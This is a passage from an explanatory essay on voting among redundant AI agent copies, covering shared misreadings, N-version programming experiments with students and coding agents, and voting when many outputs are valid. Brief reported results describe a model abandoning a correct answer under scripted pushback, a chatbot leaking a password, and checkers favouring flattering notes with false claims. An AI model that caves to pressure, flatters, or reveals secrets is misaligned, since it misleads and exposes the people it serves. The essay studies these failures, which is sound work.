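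Whether rewording changes the task depends on the question. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) reports a manual check of alternative interpretations of questions from two datasets. In the sample from BoolQ, every valid interpretation had the same answer as the original question, so voting across interpretations could cancel noise errors without mixing different questions. In the sample from StrategyQA, about a third of the valid interpretations led to a different answer, so a vote there would include some answers to questions the user had not asked.

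Copies may also agree even after a system has identified several readings. *From Answers to Interpretations* calls this "suppression" and gives the example of a question about the Memphis Belle, for which the model recovered distinct interpretations but gave the same answer to all of them. Agreement across reworded prompts is therefore weak evidence that the original had only one reading.

### Using different models

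Another option is to use several models, in the hope that they favour different readings. Some support for this comes from Bishop's account of a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. All the faults the engineers found by comparing the programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five faults occurred in only one program, where the other two could outvote them, but two occurred in two of the three programs.

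Different models can also have different weaknesses. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested four models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces must swap places. Each model failed unusually often on a few steps, and these steps largely differed between models, so one model could help where another was weak. But the puzzle's rules determine which moves are correct, so these failures came from inability, not from ambiguous instructions.

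Disagreement between models can reveal that an instruction has more than one reading, but counting the models does not show which reading the user meant. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how models interpret ambiguous social situations, found that different models gave conflicting yet confident accounts of the same situation. If a designer added models until one account had a majority, that majority would mostly reflect which models the designer chose. Suppose one model ranks customers by revenue in 95% of samples, while two others rank them by number of orders in 95% of theirs. A vote with one sample from each model would satisfy 42% of employees, compared with 59% for a single sample from the first model.

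The copies could also discuss the task before they vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) examines groups of agents in which a majority follows instructions that favour the same wrong answer. Accuracy was substantially higher when the agents took turns contributing to a shared line of reasoning than when they voted on finished answers, because the minority could influence the reasoning before the group settled. The tests used problems with verifiable answers, where an argument can show that a proposed answer is wrong. In the customer example, a minority copy could usefully point out that "top" might mean number of orders, but no argument from the prompt alone could establish that this employee meant that.

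### Evidence from the environment

An agent that can search files or read earlier messages may find information that the prompt lacks, such as last quarter's customer report. This new evidence can raise the limit in Dietrich and List's theorem. The limit depends on how many independent pieces of evidence the agent finds, not on how many copies read them.

Suppose each relevant document shows the ranking that the employee wants 70% of the time, whichever ranking that is. A hundred copies that follow the same document will be right 70% of the time. If three copies each consult a different document, and the documents err independently, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time. Five such documents would raise this to 84%. Dietrich and List describe the same contrast between jurors who share one body of evidence and jurors who each obtain a separate item. The classical theorem can apply in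 the second case, but only as long as each additional juror has new independent evidence.

A company drive is unlikely to contain many independent documents about what one employee means by "top". Three reports based on the same template might provide little more evidence than one. Asking the employee would usually produce better evidence than any of the reports.

### Waiting for later steps

An agent may discover a misreading later in the task. If the next instruction is to thank the ten customers for their frequent orders, the agent might notice that the hotel chain at the top of its list has ordered only twice. The copies that voted at the earlier step did not have this clue, but an agent that can go back could use it to redo the list.

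Pushkin and Abbé show how looking ahead can repair errors that voting cannot. In their puzzle with 13 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini failed more than half the time on a few of the 195 moves, often by leaving one piece out of a long row of identical pieces. When a separate call handled each move, the model never completed the puzzle with first-to-ahead-by-3 voting. Their method, LEAD, has the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then combines the predictions for the next move. It succeeded in 76% of runs.

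Looking ahead can work in the puzzle because a wrong move may lead to a position that contradicts the rules or the model's other predictions. An unintended customer list may never lead to a contradiction, because the agent can put the ten names on a slide, look up their addresses and send invitations whichever ranking it used. By the time a clue appears, the invitations may already have gone out. If the system passes only the latest result to each new step, a later copy also may not have the original instruction, so it could not check the list against it.

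LEAD is also limited because it looks ahead only when the first samples for a move disagree. If they all agree, it accepts the move at once. For the puzzle with 17 pieces on each side, samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé expected almost no successful runs. They increased the number of initial samples from 17 to 70, which made it more likely that at least one would differ and trigger the lookahead.

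Extra copies could help in the same way with the customer list. If 95% of samples rank by revenue, the chance that every copy does so is 42% with 17 copies but only 3% with 70. The larger group will usually contain at least one list ranked by number of orders, and a system could investigate that difference instead of outvoting it. If the model ranked by revenue every time, no number of copies would reveal the alternative.

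## How often independent copies make the same mistake

Eckhardt and Lee showed how shared failures affect a vote, but they had no data on how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. The best-known experiment on this question started a long dispute about whether programmers or their specifications are to blame for these shared failures.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

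In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program without discussing it with one another. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

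Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests, eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

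The students' shared training does not seem to explain this, because every common fault the researchers examined involved programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from California failed on all of them, although the California program failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall.

Voting still helped a lot. The published counts imply that a vote of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 tests in a million, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one test in a million.

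The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. In one case, programmers had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They could do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

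In another case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision that the researchers prescribed to keep small rounding differences from counting as failures. This fault made more than one of the four programs fail on the same test only eight times. Programs can therefore share a fault without often failing together.

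Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused any of the common faults. An earlier experiment with the same problem had exposed ambiguities, and they had rewritten the text to remove them. They also answered students' questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. They thought it more likely that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. The experiment therefore shows how often people make the same mistakes after the known ambiguities have been removed, but it provides little evidence about how often people misread a specification in the same way.

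### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and three of his former students objected to the experiment in a series of papers. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, with a six-page specification, little testing and no required communication protocol. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and his colleagues also said their own experiments had produced different results, with very few identical faults.

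In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that none of the UCLA experiments had tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA group had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and the vote then fails. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The 200 acceptance tests were only a screen for the experiment, and the students had already tested their own programs. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities also rejected independence, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on it.

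The reply is convincing on independence. Knight and Leveson claimed to have settled only that question, and only for the one problem they used. The reply does not show whether a stricter process would reduce shared faults, and they called for controlled experiments to find out.

The two sides also disagreed about how detailed a specification should be. The specification in the main UCLA experiment ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson argued that the resulting programs had practically the same design, so it was unsurprising that comparing their results turned up few identical faults. The UCLA group acknowledged that part of its specification was too detailed and limited diversity. Similarly, a more detailed prompt for redundant agents leaves less room for misreading, but it also pushes every copy towards the same method, and so towards the same mistakes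 if that method is hard to carry out.

### How far specifications are to blame

Bishop reviewed nine other experiments and concluded that ambiguities and omissions in the specification were the primary source of common faults. In an experiment with three versions of a program for shutting down a nuclear reactor, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Programmers and testers found most of the coding mistakes, but 10 of the 12 specification faults were among the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing.

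Later projects largely avoided this problem by handling programmers' questions more carefully. When a team found a problem in the specification, a coordinator sent a correction to all teams and checked that they had acted on it. In the first experiment to use this procedure, only two of 93 faults were common faults related to the specification. One came from illegible text and the other from a team that had not responded to a change. The next experiment found no specification faults after acceptance testing. That experiment also tested its programs much more thoroughly than earlier ones, so the procedure may not fully explain the result. Still, these programmers could ask what the specification meant, which copies in a vote usually cannot do.

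Bishop also describes how programs can fail together without a shared misunderstanding. Suppose an output should be true if any of several conditions is true. A program that gets one condition wrong will give a wrong output only when all the others are false, because any other true condition makes the output true anyway. The same applies to a second program that gets a different condition wrong. The two programs therefore tend to fail on the same inputs even though their faults are unrelated.

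The anti-missile program contains many conditions of this kind. According to Bishop, they could make coincident failures ten to a hundred times as common as they would be if the versions failed independently, so Knight and Leveson may have picked a program close to the worst case. The tenfold excess they found could come as much from the structure of the problem as from the way people think.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

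Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models in place of students. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models working through five coding tools, and asked each to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those programs on a million random tests.

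The table compares the two experiments. Ron and colleagues report the 115 expected coincident failures. The other figures for independent failures, and those for votes among the students' programs, follow from the published failure counts.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests failed by an average program | 702 | 387 |
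| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Tests failed by an average vote of three | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

By Knight and Leveson's measure, the agents look closer to independent than the students. The agents had 3.7 times the expected number of coincident failures, while the students had ten times the expected number. But voting cut the students' average failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by only a factor of three. The measure counts a test the same way whether two programs fail it or twenty, and the agents' failures were concentrated in a few tests that many programs failed.

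The published figures fit a breakdown in which 18 of the 48 programs fail the same 419 tests and almost every other failure affects one program at a time. In each of the three languages, there were exactly 419 tests that two or more programs failed, and no vote of three failed more than 419. Under this breakdown, a program would average about 157 shared failures and 230 individual ones. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,406 (31%) contain at least two of the 18 programs, which gives the reported average of 131 failures per vote. Voting thus removed nearly all the individual failures but only about a sixth of the shared ones. Adding copies would reduce the shared failures further, because fewer than half the programs have the fault, but only slowly. A vote of five would still fail those 419 tests about 27% of the time.

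Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions require a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle that passes through all of them has a radius of 13. Given a radius of 6, a program with this mistake reports that the points do not fit.

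Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults does not support this. The requirement to check whether the points fit inside a circle is clear enough, and the programs got the calculation wrong, which is inability in the sense used above. Ron and colleagues find an ambiguity in only two of the 15 conditions, where it is unclear which of two related angles a program should measure. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. That fault closely resembles the students' mistake with cosines, which Knight and Leveson attribute to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Similar faults can therefore be blamed on an ambiguous specification or a careless programmer, depending on who is judging.

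The researchers call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting did protect against the one very bad program, which failed more than 10,000 tests. But the experiment used only one specification, which has been public for decades. It also produced only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so it does not show how much two programs from the same agent would differ.

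### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined a much wider range of problems and took several samples from each model. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They took five samples of each combination, for a total of 900 programs per problem. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests.

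If two programs each fail 10 of 30 tests independently, they should fail together on an average of about 3.3 tests (10 × 10 / 30). On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the share rose to 72%.

Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three programs and 0.91 for five. The researchers calculated that these gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

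| How the programs in a vote were chosen | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All with the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| With at least two styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped much more than mixing prompts, even though one of the prompts asked for unconventional solutions. However, the most reliable pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the better model alone. A designer who can identify the best model may therefore gain nothing by adding others to the vote.

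Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. So counting coincident failures can understate how much the programs have in common.

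The paper attributes Knight and Leveson's results partly to shared interpretations of an ambiguous specification, an explanation Knight and Leveson had explicitly ruled out. Its own results suggest that shared failures do not require ambiguity. The researchers chose contest problems because these have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, and they excluded six problems that allowed several valid outputs, yet the models still failed together. The exact percentages may not apply to other work, because the researchers also excluded problems that most programs solved or failed badly, and they did not test the largest models.

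### When samples from one model agree

A voting agent usually takes several samples from one model. This worked well in the million-step experiment, where no step went wrong in both trial runs. But on harder questions, the samples often agree on a wrong answer.

Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* The answers were collected by 53 participants in a graduate course from three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family. The participants wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

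On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of them. The larger model was more consistent but no more accurate. Across all cases, its majority answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the smaller model.

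Many of these errors did not depend on the exact prompt. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked it. Ding found that a minority of the questions appeared to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which may explain some of the errors.

Samples can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the question. Ding shuffled the order of the four options in 48 questions and checked whether the majority still chose the same content. GPT-4.1's majority choice stayed the same across all the orderings for 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for only 35%. Both models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. If every copy in a vote sees the options in the same order, this preference affects them all, so voting does not remove it.

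Agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME, where the answer could be any of a thousand numbers and wrong answers were often scattered. The correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. (A correlation of 1 would mean that questions with more agreement were always more likely to be answered correctly, and 0 that agreement gave no indication.) An ambiguous instruction with two likely readings is more like GPQA than AIME, since copies that miss the intended reading will probably choose the other one.

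A system can still use agreement to decide when to stop sampling. In a simulation by Ding, stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples and left the error rate of the majority answer unchanged. Once most samples agree, drawing more is unlikely to change the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

A smaller test with three of Anthropic's Claude models suggests that models from different companies share some of these errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 of 46 GPQA questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance would have produced a match about 31% of the time, given how often each model chose each option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 14 shared errors. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which is too few to rule out chance. Ding calls this test exploratory, and it used only ten samples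 per question from each Claude model.

### From shared errors to shared misreadings

These experiments measure shared errors, but most of them provide little evidence about shared misreadings. Each question or program had a known right answer, and the researchers usually tried to make the instructions clear. When copies failed together, the most likely explanation was that the same thing was difficult for all of them. The results show that copies of a model, and even different models, strongly tend to go wrong in the same way. They probably also tend to read an unclear instruction in the same way, but we can't infer from a model's weakness in geometry how often it will rank customers by revenue when the user meant number of orders.

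Of the 233 instructions from which Pu and colleagues deleted details, 18 (about 8%) were "new tasks", the closest thing to a direct count of shared misreadings. An instruction qualified if every run failed by the standard of the original instruction, all the runs ended in the same state, and a language model judge decided that they had given the same answer and had completed the altered instruction as written. Any vote among these runs would have been unanimous, and the person who wrote the original instruction would have rejected the result.

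Replacing details with generic phrases such as "an appropriate color" also produced 18 new tasks, and replacing them with vaguer references such as "the file" produced 12.

The 8% figure is too uncertain to treat as the rate of shared misreading. The altered instructions came from only 13 original tasks, and one model, Gemini 3 Flash, both carried out the runs and judged them. The "state" of a run is a list of the checkpoints it passed or failed, so two runs can end in the same state with different outputs. The researchers relied on the judge to catch such cases, but the judge can make mistakes.

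The count also leaves out an important kind of shared misreading, because the judge had instructions to reject any answer that relied on an assumption the prompt did not state. Suppose every run received "List the top ten customers" and assumed that "top" meant by revenue. If the original instruction had asked for number of orders, this would be a shared misreading, but a judge following its instructions would not count it as a new task. The instruction would probably end up among the 146 that Pu and colleagues classed as outcome-critical, where every run also failed. Some of those failures may have come from a shared assumption, others from different assumptions, and others from tasks that were too hard for the model even with complete instructions.

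Every run failed on 164 of the 233 altered instructions, or 70%. The share on which the runs made the same unintended choice could be almost anywhere between the 8% that the judge identified and this 70%. Even an exact number would describe only instructions from which researchers had deliberately removed something important. To measure how often shared misreadings occur in ordinary use, researchers would have to record what users meant by their instructions and count how many copies adopted each reading.

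## Voting when several different outputs are correct

Suppose every copy correctly interprets the instruction "Write a short note thanking our largest customer", and 90% of the notes would please the employee who asked for one. Two good notes will still rarely have identical wording, so a vote that counts matching outputs will seldom find a match.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2016 that redundant computation normally relies on there being a single correct answer, which all the properly working copies give. If many answers are acceptable, the copies also have to agree on one of them.

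### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

In Christiano's example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among the 100 at random, so a single copy is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose a system returns the most common answer and breaks ties at random. Each of the 100 answers is equally likely to win, so the error rate stays at 1% however many copies vote. With three copies, all three answers differ 97% of the time (0.99 × 0.98), so the system usually just picks one of them at random. If the 99 good answers counted as the same vote, three copies would cut the error rate to 0.03%.

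Voting can also make errors more likely. Suppose there are 90 good answers, each with a probability of 1%, and one bad answer with a probability of 10%. The table shows how often the bad answer wins.

| Copies | Bad answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | about 45% |
| 50 | about 80% |
| 100 | about 97% |

Together, the good answers are nine times as common as the bad one, but the bad one is ten times as common as any single good answer. This could happen with the thank-you note if 10% of copies returned the same unfilled template, beginning "Dear Customer", while the others each wrote a different proper note.

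The usual argument for voting among language model samples assumes the opposite of what happens with the thank-you notes, where the good outputs differ from one another and the bad ones match. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition that many lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

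### Agents with many valid actions

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*. One of their tasks was to write commands for Bash, a program for controlling a computer by typing. The commands "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl" do the same thing, but an exact-match vote counts them separately. With five samples, no command won a majority in 86% of cases.

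The researchers also tested agents on a simulated shopping site and in a text game about household chores, where some tasks allow thousands of valid actions at each step. Using the model CodeLlama-34B, they compared a single output with one chosen from ten samples, either by an exact-match vote or by a method they call soft self-consistency. This method scores each output by the probabilities the model gave to its tokens and picks the one with the highest score.

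| Task | Single output | Vote of ten | Highest score of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash commands | 27.1% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Online shopping | 16.0% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Household game | 18.7% | 20.5% | 25.2% |

Scoring doesn't require outputs to match, and it helped most on the shopping and household tasks. The Bash differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Scoring can still fail, because a probable output may be a bad one. In the example with 90 good answers, a score that followed the probability of the whole output would select the bad answer whenever it appeared, which would happen 41% of the time with five samples. CodeLlama-34B is also far weaker than current models, so its success rates are weak evidence about today's agents.

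In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents based on four models on 200 questions that required looking up several documents, with each agent answering each question ten times. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, and different sequences could lead to the same answer. A system that voted on each action could therefore find disagreement even when no copy had made a mistake.

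Some of this variation was harmful. When the ten runs took at most two different sequences, the agents were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when they took four or more. Much of this gap arose because harder questions produced more varied behaviour. Voting on the final answer, which had a single right value, raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta attributes this limited gain to systematic errors, in which an early wrong action commits an agent to the wrong course.

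### Correct programs that disagree

Software engineers discovered in the 1980s that correct programs can disagree even when the specification seems to allow only one answer. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989; first published in 1987) traced this to calculations with limited precision. Two programs may calculate slightly different values for the same quantity. If the next step depends on whether that value exceeds a fixed limit, one value may be above the limit and the other below it, and the programs may then produce completely different outputs.

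For example, suppose a controller takes two-thirds of a sensor reading and stops a pump if the result is above 100. Otherwise it triples the result and runs the pump slowly if that gives at least 300, or at normal speed if it gives less. The reading is 150, and three programs keep four decimal places at each stage.

| Program | Order of calculation | Two-thirds of 150 | Three times the result | Action |
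|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 × 2, then ÷ 3 | 100 | 300 | Run slowly |
| B | 2 ÷ 3, then × 150 | 100.005 | Not needed | Stop |
| C | 1 ÷ 3, then × 2, then × 150 | 99.99 | 299.97 | Run at normal speed |

In exact arithmetic, the pump should run slowly. But an error of 0.02 in the sensor reading would matter more than this rounding, so an engineer would probably accept any of the three actions. The voter finds no majority because the three outputs differ, even though no program is faulty.

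Allowing a margin of error does not solve the problem. A voter can treat 99.99 and 100.005 as equal, but it cannot do the same with "stop" and "run at normal speed". If the programs ignore differences of up to 0.01 from the limit, the same problem arises at 100.01. Rounding to whole numbers would make these three programs agree, but 100.49 and 100.51 would then round to different numbers.

Brilliant and colleagues proved that if each program applies a rule separately, the only rule that always removes such differences is a useless one that turns every value into the same constant. With whole numbers, for example, a rule that gives the same result for any two neighbouring numbers must give the same result for 1 and 2, for 2 and 3, and so on, so it gives the same result for all of them.

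The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* traces the problem to the specification. A specification would have to fix the result of every calculation down to the last bit to allow only one valid output for every input, which is probably impossible. Some tasks also inherently have several correct results. If the instruction is to find a root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, both 2 and 3 are correct.

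One workaround is for each program to send the voter a flag when a comparison was too close to trust. The voter then ignores that program's output, which leaves fewer votes to protect against real faults. In the pump example, all three programs would send a flag, so no votes would remain.

How long the disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. If they use only the current sensor reading, they will probably agree again once it changes. For example, an aircraft's programs might disagree about its flight mode near a particular altitude, but agree again after it climbs. If one program marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, however, the programs may never agree again. Disagreement between agents can also persist, because a model's earlier choices usually stay in its prompt and influence what it does next.

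### Plans that do not fit together

Christiano saw a similar difficulty in tasks that take several steps. Suppose three copies each work out a plan and propose a first action. The system can choose one action, but only the copy that proposed it has the plan behind it. If that copy later makes a mistake, the other two can't continue its plan, so they no longer provide a backup.

Voting on each decision separately can also combine parts of plans that do not belong together. Suppose the wholesale company asks an agent to plan an event for its ten top customers. The event could be in the afternoon or evening, at a hotel or in the warehouse yard. The company would need to hire lighting only for an evening event in the yard, which has no lights.

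| | Evening? | Warehouse yard? | Hire lighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Copy 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's plan is sensible, but the majority decisions together leave the customers standing in a dark yard. More copies would not help if they split in the same proportions.

This is an example of the discursive dilemma, which List and Pettit (2002) developed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* from a puzzle legal scholars had noticed in courts. A court should find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If three judges vote in the same pattern as the three copies, most find that there was a valid contract and most find that the defendant broke it, but most also find the defendant not liable.

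List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond simple majority rule. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

- The procedure works for any combination of views, as long as each voter's own views are complete and consistent.
- It treats all voters equally.
- It decides each question only from the votes on that question, and by the same rule for every question.

No such procedure can guarantee a complete and logically consistent set of group decisions when the questions are connected like those in the table. Requiring a two-thirds majority, for example, would not avoid the problem.

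A group can avoid this problem by deciding some questions first and deriving the rest from those answers. An agent can do something similar by voting on one step at a time and including earlier decisions in the prompt. For example, once the prompt says the event will be held in the yard in the evening, every copy can infer that the event needs lights.

Even then, the result may be a plan that nobody wanted. In another example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each point, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Voting on each point separately would commit them to it anyway. An agent that builds a plan from separate votes could produce one that no copy has considered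 as a whole. Copy 1 may have chosen the evening only because it expected to use a hotel.

### Grouping outputs by meaning

The Six Sigma Agent groups answers with similar meanings before it counts votes. This works well when outputs differ only in form, as with the two Bash commands. Such differences can also mislead researchers who score answers by matching text. On the hardest questions in Mehta's experiment, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were actually right, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

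Grouping requires a standard for when two outputs are equivalent, but two acceptable outputs may not be equivalent. For example, two good thank-you notes may differ in meaning because they mention different orders. Suppose grouping combined the 90 good answers in the earlier example into 30 groups of three. Each group would have a probability of 3%, so the bad answer, at 10%, would still win most large votes.

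If all 90 good notes went into one group, a vote of three would have an error rate of 2.8% and a vote of five 0.9%. But to group them this way, the system would need a way to distinguish the good notes from the bad template, and it could then reject the template without a vote.

Grouping by similarity can also make the groups inconsistent. One note may be close to a second, and the second close to a third, even though the first is not close to the third. The winner may then depend on where the system draws the boundaries between groups.

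### Voting on whether an output is acceptable

A system can have copies vote on whether a proposed output is good enough, instead of counting matching outputs. Christiano suggested that three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve. The system would choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals. This can reduce errors as long as copies that work properly recognise good actions more often than chance.

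The approach has a precedent in software engineering. A recovery block runs one algorithm and submits its output to an acceptance test, which classifies it as right or wrong. If the output fails, the system returns to its earlier state and tries another algorithm. Knight and Paul Ammann developed a variation called a retry block, which runs the same algorithm again on slightly altered input (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*).

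They tried this on seven faults from programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment, by moving each radar point a small distance. A single retry eliminated failures from four faults. For another, even three retries with the largest movement cut the failure rate by only a quarter. These figures assume a perfect acceptance test, which few tasks have.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, presented at a workshop in 2026) uses language models as the acceptance test. One model call generates an output, and n separate calls check it. If at least k checkers approve, the system returns the output. Otherwise, it generates a new one and checks again.

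Let b be the share of generated outputs that are bad, and let p_g and p_b be the probabilities that a good and a bad output receive enough approvals. The share of returned outputs that are bad is then

b × p_b / (b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g)

Suppose 10% of the thank-you notes are bad, each checker approves 90% of good notes and 20% of bad ones, and the system requires approval from at least four of six checkers. If the checkers err independently, a good note passes 98.4% of the time and a bad one 1.7% of the time. Only about 0.2% of the approved notes are then bad, even if no two good notes match.

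Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks, requiring four approvals out of six in both. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem, and a scripted reply then insisted the answer was wrong. The model switched to an incorrect answer in 62 of 100 trials. With checking, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, and the process cost about 6.6 times as much as generating an answer without checks.

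The second task is more relevant here because it has many acceptable outputs. A customer service chatbot had to respond to a trick question without revealing a password. It revealed the password in 11 of 50 trials without checks, while 3.2% of the 1,000 replies accepted by the checkers were unsafe. The checkers wrongly rejected only one safe reply. The simple formula had predicted that 2.2% of accepted replies would be unsafe. It underestimates errors because the more convincing bad outputs pass the checks.

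For the error rate to keep falling as the system adds checkers, the output that checkers are most likely to approve must be a good one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible outputs is enormous. If that output is bad, extra checkers amplify their shared preference for it, just as extra votes amplify a shared misreading. Suppose 90% of notes are good and 10% are flattering but contain a false claim, and each checker approves good notes 90% of the time and flattering ones 95% of the time. If all the checkers must approve, the share of returned notes that contain the false claim is 13% with six checkers, 25% with 20 and 62% with 50.

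The method therefore requires a standard that checkers can apply, rather than one right answer. In the password task, the standard was a clear rule. It is harder to judge whether an employee would be happy to send a particular note, and neither experiment tested a standard of that kind.

### Choosing one plan or convention in advance

To avoid combining incompatible plans, a system can choose one complete plan and include it in every later prompt. List and Pettit describe a similar strategy in which a group adopts one person's judgments. The group's judgments are then consistent because that person's are. Including the plan in the prompt also addresses Christiano's concern, since any copy can continue the plan if another fails.

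Discussion might bring the copies' views close enough together for ordinary voting to work. List and Pettit cite a condition under which voting always works. There must be an odd number of voters, and it must be possible to line them up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle voter on every question, so its decisions are as consistent as that voter's. The three copies planning the event cannot be lined up this way.

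Choosing a plan in advance requires a way to judge whole plans, such as having checkers vote on whether each plan is acceptable. Later votes can then compare each step with the plan, but they will not correct the plan itself. If the plan puts the event on a public holiday, every copy may send invitations for that date. A short plan also leaves many choices open, such as the wording of the invitations, so later steps may still have several correct outputs.

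A convention in the prompt can narrow these choices further, as MAKER's prompted strategy did for the Towers of Hanoi. For Bash, a designer could require single-letter options in alphabetical order, so that "ls -lrt" is the only accepted form of that command.

An output must now follow the convention as well as satisfy the user. A copy that returns "ls -ltr" has produced a working command, but its vote does not count toward the conventional answer. The designer also has to find a rule that leaves exactly one acceptable output in every case. A rule can fix the order of options in a command, but to make every copy write the same thank-you note, it would have to include the note's full text.

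## How an agent can detect ambiguity and when a question is worth its cost

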